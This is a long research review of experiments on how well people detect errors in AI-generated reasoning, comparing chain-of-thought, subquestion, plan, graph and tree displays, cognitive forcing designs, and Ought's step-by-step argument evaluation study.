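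How researchers plant errors also affects which kinds they test. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In programming, *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work that identified ten bug patterns in AI-written code that differ from human bugs. Reviewers who are good at finding typical human bugs may therefore be less good at finding these.

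Experts do catch naturally occurring omissions. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a mathematician gave AI-written proofs only half marks because they failed to state that a graph was connected, which the argument required. In a study that *OmitEHR* (2026) cites, clinicians reviewed 147 AI summaries of patients' records and flagged 46 omissions but only five invented details. The number of omissions the experts missed is unknown.

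Reports of natural errors can be wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers examined 108 passages that crowdworkers had marked as containing errors or propaganda, and judged only 45.3% of the marks correct. Not all of the texts were AI-written, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well people would locate errors in AI reasoning.

Even careful expert review can leave the number of errors uncertain. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results, but some gaps were unresolved and reviewers had not fully verified every proof. Some of the reviewers' judgments also needed correcting. Thorough review also takes time. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), people needed about 30 to 60 minutes to find and classify the errors in a single chain of legal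 reasoning.

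## Are subquestions and diagrams easier to check than prose?

People seem to find errors more easily when reasoning is split into separate steps than when it is written in paragraphs. It is still unclear whether arranging the steps as subquestions or as a diagram helps further. The two experiments that compare formats most directly seem to have opposite results, largely because they made different comparisons.

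### Subquestions and plans

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six ways and showed the results to 50 people from university classes. Besides an ordinary chain of thought, the formats included:

- **Ordered subquestions** (known as least-to-most): the model lists up to six subquestions and answers them in order.
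- **Plan, then solve**: the model writes a plan and then carries it out.
- **Template**: the model takes a general method for that type of problem and applies it.
- **Several chains**: the model writes five chains of thought and takes the most common answer.
- **Direct answer**: the model gets no instruction to reason. Its responses still contained steps in which the researchers could plant errors, so this was not an answer-only condition.

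Each person received one kind of problem (grade-school mathematics, logic puzzles or factual questions). For the error-detection task, they saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors planted in some versions. They had to choose the step with the error or answer "No error" or "I cannot determine".

| Format | Noticed the reasoning was flawed | False alarms | Named the right step | Votes for most helpful |
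|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Ordered subquestions | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |
| Several chains | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |

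Lim and colleagues conclude that the simple chain of thought supports checking best, but their counts don't establish that it beats subquestions. People missed the right step once with a chain of thought and twice with subquestions. They raised two false alarms with a chain of thought and five with subquestions, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in four. Reliably detecting a real difference between false-alarm rates of 8% and 21% would take roughly 110 clean examples in each format, and the study had about 25.

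The column for naming the right step also leaves out people who sensed an error but didn't pick a step. Across all the flawed examples, people found the right step in 88% of the chains of thought and 73% of the subquestion lists, a difference that could still be due to chance. A "false alarm" includes the answer "I cannot determine", so some of the five people who raised one with subquestions may just have been unsure.

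The evidence on plans is stronger. People named the right step far less often with a plan than with a chain of thought, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004, treating the judgments as independent). But none of the 12 people who found the right step in a plan also chose the right description of the error, compared with 10 of 21 for the chain of thought. Perhaps the same mistake appeared both in the plan and where the model carried it out, which would make "the step with the error" ambiguous. If so, the difficulty of pinpointing errors in plans matters less to someone who only has to decide whether to accept the answer.

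The researchers also didn't test every format on the same kinds of errors. They planted errors in all six formats for mathematics and logic questions, but for factual questions they used only the subquestions and templates, where they could change a fact without altering the source text. Nobody had to find a factual error in a chain of thought, so the difference between formats partly reflects a difference between kinds of question.

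Seeing the same problem six times probably also made the task easier. Someone who had worked out the solution from one format could compare it with the next, which may be why people noticed 92–96% of the flaws in every format. The problems were short, averaging just under four steps, and the researchers kept only the 27 out of 140 that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. The experiment therefore measured whether people could find flaws planted in solutions to problems GPT-5 could solve, not whether they would have caught the model's own wrong answers.

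### Preference and performance

Plans received the most votes for overall helpfulness, although people were worse at naming the right step with plans than with any other format except the template. Subquestions received the most votes for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong (13, against 10 for the chain of thought) and for helping people evaluate a solution critically (16 against 6). The chain of thought received the most votes for making incorrect steps easy to detect (16 against 9).

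A format's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how well people check answers with it, though the mismatch is smaller than Lim and colleagues suggest. Plans won the preference vote by only 13 to 11. Lim and colleagues also warn that people trust the preferred formats highly and are less willing to verify them. But people said they would rely most on the chain of thought, rating it 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for plans and 3.52 for subquestions. Their willingness to verify hardly differed. On a scale from 1 ("I would definitely verify it") to 5 ("I would not"), the averages were 2.44 for the chain of thought, 2.46 for subquestions and 2.64 for plans.

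Subquestions also didn't help people agree on which step mattered most. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.19 with subquestions and 0.30 with a chain of thought. Numbered subquestions show the order of an argument, but readers still have to work out which subanswer the conclusion depends on most.

### Graphs, colours and summaries

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for structured displays. They gave 125 undergraduates four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Each student judged ten solutions in one format and had to name the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

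The plain format presented the reasoning as paragraphs. The interactive text split the same reasoning into steps that students could go through one at a time. The code version turned each step into a line of pseudocode. The graph put the numbers in the problem and the intermediate results in boxes, with lines showing which calculation produced which result. All three interactive versions also put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own colour.

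| Format | Correct judgments | Named the right step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. A student who marked every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix so that each student would see all nine types of error without judging 18 solutions. But it left only about 30 judgments of correct solutions per format, too few to tell whether the graph also led students to mark more correct solutions wrong.

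The figures for naming the right step are better evidence. A student who suspected an error but hadn't found it would have had to guess among four to seven steps, and been right at most a quarter of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 85.2% therefore suggests that the interactive displays helped students find errors.

The experiment provides less evidence about the graph itself. Interactive text, which had the colours, summary and step controls but no diagram, accounted for 7 points of the graph's 12-point advantage in correct judgments and 13 points of its 19-point advantage in naming the right step. The differences in correct judgments between the interactive formats were not statistically significant. The experiment can't separate the effects of the colours, summary and step controls, because all three interactive formats included some version of each.

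The time saved is also uncertain. Students took about seven seconds less with the graph than with plain text, but times varied widely (a standard deviation of about 41 seconds), and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper prints the same overall test result for correct judgments, for naming the right step and for time. Three different measures would almost never produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably mistakes. The paper reports separate, differing results for the comparisons between pairs of formats.

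### Why do the two experiments seem to disagree?

The two experiments presented "plain" reasoning differently. Lim and colleagues displayed every format, including the chain of thought, as a list of separate steps. Their chain of thought therefore partly resembled the interactive text that did well in the other experiment, and they didn't compare either of their decomposed formats with paragraphs. Together, the results suggest that separating the steps may help, while adding plans or subquestions may make little difference or even hinder people.

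Zhou and colleagues put the same solution, including any errors, into all four formats, whereas Lim and colleagues prompted GPT-5 separately for each format, so their solutions also varied in wording, length and detail. If one format happened to produce a clearer explanation of a problem, the effect of that clarity would be counted as an effect of the format.

The share of wrong solutions can change which format helps people judge most accurately. The table shows how many judgments would have been correct with two mixes of right and wrong solutions, based on the rates at which Lim's participants noticed flaws and raised false alarms.

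| Format | Half of the solutions flawed | Nine in ten flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 92.0% | 91.7% |
| Ordered subquestions | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Plan, then solve | 88.3% | 94.3% |

The chain of thought does best when half of the solutions are flawed, but plans overtake it with the mix that Zhou and colleagues used. That mix contains so little sound reasoning that false alarms hardly matter. Each rate comes from about 25 judgments, so the exact order means little. But a format that makes people more suspicious of everything would look helpful in one experiment and harmful in the other.

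Both experiments used problems that university students could solve without help. A reader can check every step of a four-step solution in any format, so a diagram can add little. Structure should matter more when a solution is too long to read in full.

### What do people gain from a hierarchy?

Neither experiment tested a subquestion tree. The subquestions in Lim's experiment formed a single list, and the model could see the original question and its earlier subanswers when it answered each one, so it did not answer them in isolation as in factored decomposition. The graph in Zhou's experiment showed how numbers fed into calculations and contained no subquestions.

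Two smaller studies used formats closer to a tree. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) took raw reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had another model group the steps into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. Readers could open a phase to see its parts, then open those to see the original text. Eighteen people each reviewed three traces, one as raw text, one as a hierarchy of blocks and one as a timeline.

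| | Raw trace | Hierarchy | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Median quality of summary (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Preferred this format | 1 | 11 | 6 |

People wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the hierarchy or the timeline than with the raw trace, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". People didn't judge the answers any better, but the problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. In one problem, they only had to check how many clips somebody had sold in two months. People didn't finish significantly faster with either display, possibly because opening and closing the boxes took up the time they saved on reading.

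Readers can know how a trace is organised without knowing whether it is right. With the hierarchy, people in the study could estimate almost exactly how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, because the display gave them the figure. With raw text, they were typically off by nearly 15 percentage points. But a model can spend most of its trace rechecking a wrong answer, and a block labelled "verification" doesn't show whether the checks were any good.

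Felder and colleagues had also built a diagram of boxes and arrows, but dropped it after trying it with four experts. In long traces, the lines crossed and people had to search for the next step. The graph in Zhou's experiment showed at most seven steps, so it may not work as well for a reasoning model's output, which can run to thousands of words.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Hippo, a system that arranges DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree, with each topic branching into narrower ones, and pauses when it needs information from the user. Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and an editable plain-text version for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money.

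People rated the tree much higher than plain text for making the logic easy to follow (6.00 against 3.44 out of 7) and for making them aware of the assumptions in the reasoning (6.25 against 4.69). They also felt more confident about their decision (6.06 against 5.06). The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether this confidence was justified. It also can't show how much the tree itself contributed, because only the tree version stopped to ask people questions.

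With Hippo, seven people felt more cautious about the final response and seven felt less cautious. One of the less cautious people explained that after working through the reasoning, they trusted the response to reflect their feedback. An interactive tree may therefore have the same risk as other displays that give a feeling of understanding, because the reader sees the conclusion as partly their own.

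Hippo also shows that using a tree takes a lot of attention. An early version required confirmation at every box, and people soon lost patience. In the final version, nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing, and only three people did afterwards. Some people wanted to see the broad topics before choosing which to open, but Hippo followed the order of the original reasoning and finished one branch before starting the next.

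In Hippo, DeepSeek-R1 writes one running chain of thought and GPT-4o sorts it into branches by topic, so the branches are not independently answered subquestions. If later reasoning relies on an early mistake, the mistake could appear in several branches that look separate. Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the response. Pang and colleagues caution that these links reflect similar meaning and do not show which reasoning caused the sentence.

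*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes ReasonDiag, another system, which aims more directly at finding errors. It combines an automatic error detector with diagrams of how the steps connect. The paper evaluates ReasonDiag through two case studies and interviews with 16 people, which can show that people find the tool useful but not that they catch more errors with it. A controlled experiment would also need to separate the benefit of the diagrams from that of the detector flagging suspicious steps.

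### Proofs and argument diagrams

Mathematicians have also tried arranging reasoning in levels. Uri Leron proposed in 1983 that teachers present the main line of a proof first and leave the details to lower levels. In *How to Write a Proof* (1995), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recommended numbered steps, each with its own proof made up of smaller numbered steps.

Lamport's main example is an error in a textbook proof, which he first found while expanding the proof for a class. About twenty years later he reread the proof and could see nothing wrong with it. He then started rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error within minutes. This is one story from an advocate of the method, but it suggests that structure can expose a mistake that careful reading misses. The benefit may come from building the structure, though, and a reader who gets a finished tree from an AI system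 doesn't do that work.

Pang and colleagues note that logicians diagram arguments to evaluate them. A diagram can show whether a conclusion needs all of its supporting claims or only some of them, which a list of subquestions usually leaves out. This difference can greatly affect how likely the argument is to hold. A tree that uses the same lines in both cases would obscure the difference as much as prose does.

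A tree might also make some omissions easier to see. In the airline example, suppose the system generated a subquestion about the suitcase fee for airline B but not for airline A. When the branches are side by side, only B's would have a box for the suitcase. A reader of prose would have to remember the subquestions about B to notice the gap. But if the system left out the suitcase fee for both airlines, the branches would match and the tree would look complete.

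### What would a fair test hold constant?

A fair test would start with a subquestion tree and write out its subquestions and subanswers as prose, in the same order and almost the same words. Both versions would contain the same error in the same place, or lack the same step. If the tree had colours, a summary or boxes that open and close, the prose would need equivalent features. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with the interactive graph.

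A model can answer all the subquestions in one context or each in a separate context, and researchers can display either set of answers as a tree or as prose. Testing all four combinations would show whether a benefit came from the layout or from the separate contexts. Testing the effect of separate contexts would require the model's own mistakes, because they would make no difference to errors that researchers planted.

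Researchers comparing these formats should show each person a problem only once, make about half of the answers wrong, and include a group that sees only the answer. They should report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, and count "I can't tell" separately from a false alarm. They should also record how long people take, because a tree that improves judgment by making people read for twice as long might be no better than prose with more time.

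Above all, the reasoning should be too long to check in full. Suppose a tree has four subanswers at the top, each supported by four below it, and each of those 16 supported by four more, making 64 at the bottom. One of the 64 is wrong, and it makes the subanswers that depend on it wrong too. A reader could pick out the wrong subanswer among the four at the top, then among the four that support it, then among the four below that, inspecting only 12 in all. If they pick correctly 80% of the time at each level, they find the original error 51% of the time. A reader who inspects 12 of the 64 bottom subanswers at random, and recognises the error 80% of the time when they see it, finds it only 15% of the time.

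The advantage of a tree depends on the reader recognising a wrong subanswer near the top, which may be nearly as hard as judging the final answer. If the reader can only guess at the upper two levels, they usually follow the wrong branch, find the error 5% of the time, and would do better to read at random. No experiment has measured how well people choose which branch of an AI's reasoning to follow, and solutions with four to seven steps are too short to test this.

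## Is it better to show people the subanswers or have them answer the subquestions?

Having people answer the subquestions themselves might prevent some of the easy acceptance that displayed reasoning seems to encourage, because they can't skim the questions as they could a list of subanswers. In the one experiment that compares the two approaches directly, people who answered the subquestions followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's subanswers, but they also rejected right advice more often. Neither group did as well as people who saw only the AI's verdict.

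### Four ways to check a claim

He and colleagues had 233 online workers judge whether ten factual claims were true or false. Each claim combined several facts. One of them was about the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), and GPT-3.5 split it into three parts, which amount to these subquestions:

1. Is GATS a treaty?
2. Was its purpose to extend the multilateral trading system to services?
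3. Do all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it?

A second model answered each subquestion from Wikipedia passages, and the system combined the subanswers into a verdict. The claim is true only if all three parts are true. They are, and the AI's verdict was correct.

Everyone worked on each claim before seeing the AI's verdict and could then change their mind. They all had the same nine passages, three for each subquestion, but the procedure differed between four groups:

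- **Verdict only:** people read the passages on one page, judged the claim, and then saw the AI's verdict.
- **Subanswers shown:** people did the same, but the AI's subquestions and subanswers appeared with its verdict.
- **Subquestions answered:** people answered each subquestion from its three passages, and then saw the AI's verdict and subanswers beside their own subanswers.
- **Passages rated:** people also rated how useful each passage was for answering its subquestion.

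The AI was right about seven of the ten claims. The first three rows of the table come from the paper, and the rest are calculated from its results for each claim. RSR is the share of correct first answers that people kept after seeing wrong advice.

| | Verdict only | Subanswers shown | Subquestions answered | Passages rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
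| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| d′ | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| *c* | −0.76 | −0.88 | −0.62 | −0.56 |

Showing people the subanswers led them to follow 76% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 66% when they saw only the verdict. They followed its correct verdicts about equally often either way.

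Answering the subquestions undid that harm, but accuracy on the other seven claims fell from 86% to 80%. The two groups had nearly the same d′, so answering the subquestions seems mainly to have made people less willing to follow the AI. It did little or nothing to help them tell right advice from wrong. Because most of the advice was right, the two groups had almost the same overall accuracy.

Someone who copied every verdict would have scored 70%, and only the verdict-only group did better than that. This group had more to go on than the answer-only groups in most other experiments, because its members had read the evidence and formed a view before seeing the AI's verdict. Everyone in the experiment formed a view first, so it can't show whether doing so is useful.

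He and colleagues also conclude that showing the subanswers made people rely on the AI more, because agreement rose from 80% to 83%. Their table of comparisons doesn't list this rise as significant, but it does list the fall in RSR from 0.73 to 0.47, which is better evidence that the subanswers led people to give up right answers of their own. People's ratings of their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though their decisions did.

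### Only three wrong verdicts

The results for wrong advice depend on just three claims. The table shows how many people judged each one correctly.

| Claim | Verdict only | Subanswers shown | Subquestions answered | Passages rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Orient Express company changed its name and helped launch an Irish luxury train (true, but the AI said false) | 33.3% | 15.0% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
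| Details about a species of moth (false, but the AI said true) | 9.3% | 8.3% | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| A group of emigrants crossed the Cumberland Gap without slaves (false, but the AI said true) | 59.3% | 50.0% | 62.9% | 43.9% |

He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can beat one-step advice when the AI is misleading. It did for the moth claim and, by a small margin, for the emigrants claim. But people who answered the subquestions did much worse on the Orient Express claim, and across all three claims they and the verdict-only group both scored 34%.

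Leaving out a single claim can change which group does better. The verdict-only group leads by 46% to 39% without the moth claim, but the group that answered the subquestions leads by 44% to 34% without the Orient Express claim. A different set of three claims could easily have favoured either group.

The comparison with people who saw the subanswers is a little more reliable, because answering the subquestions helped with two claims and made no real difference to the third. But both of the claims it helped with were false claims that the AI had called true. Answering three subquestions may make people more likely to call any claim false, because they have to answer yes to all three to call it true.

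Results on the other claims offer some support for this explanation. Across all five true claims, accuracy was 69% for people who saw the subanswers and 63% for people who answered the subquestions. Across the five false claims, it was 65% and 69%, respectively. People who answered the subquestions may therefore seem better at catching the AI's mistakes partly because they were readier to answer "false", which would do harm if the AI mostly called true claims false. Other researchers could test this using the participants' individual decisions, which He and colleagues have published.

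### Why did people reject good advice?

When the AI was right, people who answered the subquestions were less accurate than people who saw only its verdict. More than half of that difference comes from one claim about Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who served in the US Navy. The claim was true and the AI said so, but the passages didn't contain enough information to settle one of its three parts. Of the people who answered the subquestions, 50% judged the claim correctly, compared with 80% of those who saw only the verdict.

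Those people had looked for evidence for each part and found none for one of them, so their doubt was sensible. People who read all nine passages on one page may not have noticed the gap, or may have noticed it and accepted the AI's verdict anyway. The AI happened to be right in this case, but an AI that asserts things its sources don't support will often be wrong.

Participants also made mistakes, answering 73% of the subquestions correctly on average. If their errors were independent, they would have answered all three subquestions about a claim correctly only 39% of the time. Their disagreement with one of the AI's subanswers was therefore weak evidence that the AI was wrong, but they got no feedback to learn this from.

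The experiment favoured decomposition in some ways. The researchers kept only claims that GPT-3.5 had split correctly, and every wrong verdict came with one or two wrong subanswers for people to find. Nobody had to notice a missing subquestion, like the one about the suitcase fee in the airline example. When a subquestion is missing, people who have answered all the others themselves might even be more confident in the wrong result.

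The rules for excluding participants may also have affected the results. He and colleagues removed anyone who switched from an answer that agreed with the AI to the opposite answer three or more times, because they took this as a sign of careless clicking. But participants who noticed a faulty subanswer would have had a good reason to switch.

### Did care make the difference?

He and colleagues then looked for differences among the people who had answered the subquestions, including those who also rated passages. They called the half who had answered more subquestions correctly "high consideration" and the other half "low consideration".

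| | More subquestions correct | Fewer subquestions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of whole claims | 70% | 58% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 78% | 70% |
| RAIR | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| RSR | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The paper takes this as support for its prediction that the procedure works when people consider the steps properly. But nobody assigned people to be careful or careless. People who answer more subquestions correctly may be better at reading or at finding facts in a passage, and such people would probably do better with any display.

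The two measures also overlap, because judging a claim mostly consists of judging its three parts. A person who misreads a passage can therefore score lower on both. Similarly, people who judge the parts correctly will usually judge the claim correctly too, whether or not answering the subquestions helped them.

Even the better half scored only 70%, about the same as the whole verdict-only group, including its weaker members. A fair comparison would be with the people in the verdict-only group who were best at finding facts in passages, but that group answered no subquestions, so there is no equivalent way to identify them.

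The better half also wasn't any better at resisting wrong advice (the RSR values were nearly identical). It did better on RAIR, the share of cases in which people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer. So if care did help, it helped people accept good advice.

The experiment did try to make people more careful by asking some of them, chosen at random, to rate the passages. Over ten claims, they had to give 90 ratings as well as answer 30 subquestions. People who rated passages answered fewer subquestions correctly than people who didn't, and their overall accuracy was the lowest of any group. They reported a higher mental load than all the other groups and more frustration than the verdict-only group. He and colleagues suggest that the load outweighed any benefit. Rating passages may also have been the wrong way to make people careful, since it took their attention away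 from the claim itself.

### Making people think before they see the answer

He and colleagues modelled the ratings on cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision to make people think. Doctors use some of these, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such functions also make people think about an AI's suggestions.

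Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

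Those mistakes were omissions. If the AI overlooked the rice on a plate of chicken, beans and rice, its figures for replacing the beans could all be accurate, so the reader would have to look at the plate to notice the missing rice.

Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note about the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the AI's suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. A comparison group had no AI.

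| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted its suggestions (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

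When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient. Even with forcing, people did far worse than those who had no AI, so it reduced overreliance but didn't come close to eliminating it.

Forcing didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, which suggests that it made people less accurate when the AI was right. The reported averages imply that they picked the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals with forcing and 72% without it. These figures are rough because they are calculated from rounded and adjusted averages, but they show the same trade-off as answering the subquestions did.

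The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so it's unclear whether people benefited from making a choice first or just from seeing the AI's suggestion later. Choosing first would give people something to compare with the AI's list, which should help them notice a missing ingredient.

### Who puts up with the extra effort?

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people like the most effective designs least. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do better with designs they trusted less and were less keen to use. But the average ratings differ only slightly. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. They didn't find the task more difficult with forcing (2.84 out of 5, compared with 2.86).

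The drawback was clearer for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues used a short questionnaire about this trait to split participants in half. In the higher-scoring half, forcing lowered trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and the wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating changed significantly in the other half.

People with a high need for cognition liked forcing less but gained more from it in one respect. When the AI was wrong, their share of fully correct choices (the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

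That warning applies mainly to choosing a replacement ingredient, because that is where most of the gap between the two halves appeared. People had to choose the replacement without the AI's help once they had rejected its suggestion. Both halves improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, where the AI had made its mistake, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

### Partial explanations and questions

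Another approach is to give people part of the reasoning and have them complete it. De Jong and colleagues studied such partial explanations in 2025, and *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) classifies their work as a form of cognitive forcing. In a decomposition, the system could display some subanswers and leave others blank. This would take less effort than answering every subquestion, but the benefit would depend on which ones were blank. In the Mozart example, suppose the display gave the wrong date of death, 1781, and asked the reader to work out Mozart's age at death. The reader would subtract correctly, get 25 and confirm the wrong answer. They would catch the mistake only if the date were left blank.

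An AI system can also phrase its explanation as a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) report in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me* that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when the AI did this than when it stated the explanation outright. The study had 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, which describes the method as helping people explain things to themselves.

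For instance, suppose somebody argues that the climate can't be warming because last summer was cold. An AI system could reply that one summer is too short a period to show a trend, or it could ask, "Is one summer long enough to show a trend?" The reader still has to answer the question, but now knows which part of the argument to check. Answering also takes much less effort than reading three passages about GATS, because everything the reader needs is in the argument. But a question can also mislead the reader if the AI has misunderstood the argument, because it will direct their attention to the wrong place.

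Another approach starts from the person's own reasoning. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang et al., 2025) compared two AI systems for making investment decisions. One recommended what to do, while the other responded to people's own reasons for a decision and built on them. The second fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas. Feedback that builds on a person's own reasons may therefore fail to raise considerations they overlooked.

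### When is it worth making people do the work?

Both Buçinca and colleagues and He and colleagues propose saving the demanding procedures for cases where they are likely to help, such as when the AI is unsure of its answer. By a rough estimate from the results for the ten claims, having people answer the subquestions would beat showing them the subanswers only when the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. Showing only the verdict, after people had read the evidence, would do better than either unless the AI was almost always wrong. These estimates assume that people would follow right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as they did for the ten claims.

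These thresholds depend on the same three wrong verdicts, so they could change a lot with other claims. They also assume that somebody can tell in advance which answers are doubtful. An AI's stated confidence could identify those answers if it were reliable, but people would then check its confident mistakes the least.

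## Can people judge a long piece of work by checking its parts?

People can learn something about a long piece of work from its parts, but they often miss problems that appear only when someone looks at the parts together. The clearest success was in programming, where people could see the whole program, run it and repair it. The four main experiments, from 2020 to 2024, used AI models far weaker than current ones. But some of the difficulties came from how people judged the parts and combined their verdicts, and a better model would not necessarily remove them.

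### Can separate verdicts add up to a sound one?

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested the factored cognition hypothesis in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* by examining whether people who each see one small step of an argument can together tell whether its conclusion is true. The experiment involved no AI. According to Evans, one of the researchers, it was meant to test whether debate and related approaches to AI oversight could work.

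An Ought employee read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review added quotations that counted against each step.

Each judge was meant to see only one step. Some read the main claim and its subclaims, and said how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others read one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps did. That rule is too strict when an argument needs only some of its subclaims.

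Ought compared these trees with two simpler versions, one with the claim alone and one with quotations attached directly to the claim.

| What judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations (one step) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

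The trees did better than the 51% that rejecting every claim would have scored, but their scores are inflated because Ought chose the rule for combining people's ratings after seeing the data, and chose a different rule for each row. The first row gives an idea of how much this can add. People in that row saw only the claim, with no evidence, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false claims, but the chosen rule still scored 55%.

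For the trees, the chosen rule passed a step if roughly its lowest rating was above 23%, so one strong doubter could get a claim rejected. If the rule instead requires the 25th percentile of the ratings to be above 50%, accuracy drops below 60%. About half of the true claims then pass, along with 9 of the 25 false ones, for a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 1.5 under the chosen rule.

Only the last two rows test decomposition, because the judges in the first row had no evidence. The results in those two rows are almost identical, and Ought says they don't show whether the deeper trees were better. People judging the main claim in the deeper trees could also read somewhat more text. No group judged complete trees, so the experiment can't show how much keeping the judges apart reduced accuracy.

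### What gets lost between the parts?

Ought's researchers reviewed the nine false claims that passed under the second rule. In eight of them, judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing. Eight claims, mostly the same ones, had single steps that were still too complicated to judge reliably.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Someone with the whole review could work this out because it mentions that one activist is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the person arguing against the claim could quote only 200 characters.

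Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Nobody could point out this gap in the argument, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no sentence in the review describes the gap.

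The same rule rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, the reader has to infer that a film is experimental from two paragraphs describing its scenes, and a few short quotations can't give the same impression.

Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and their average rating was usually above 50% even for false claims. Ought proposed larger trees, better instructions, and rebuttals in people's own words, but had not tested them.

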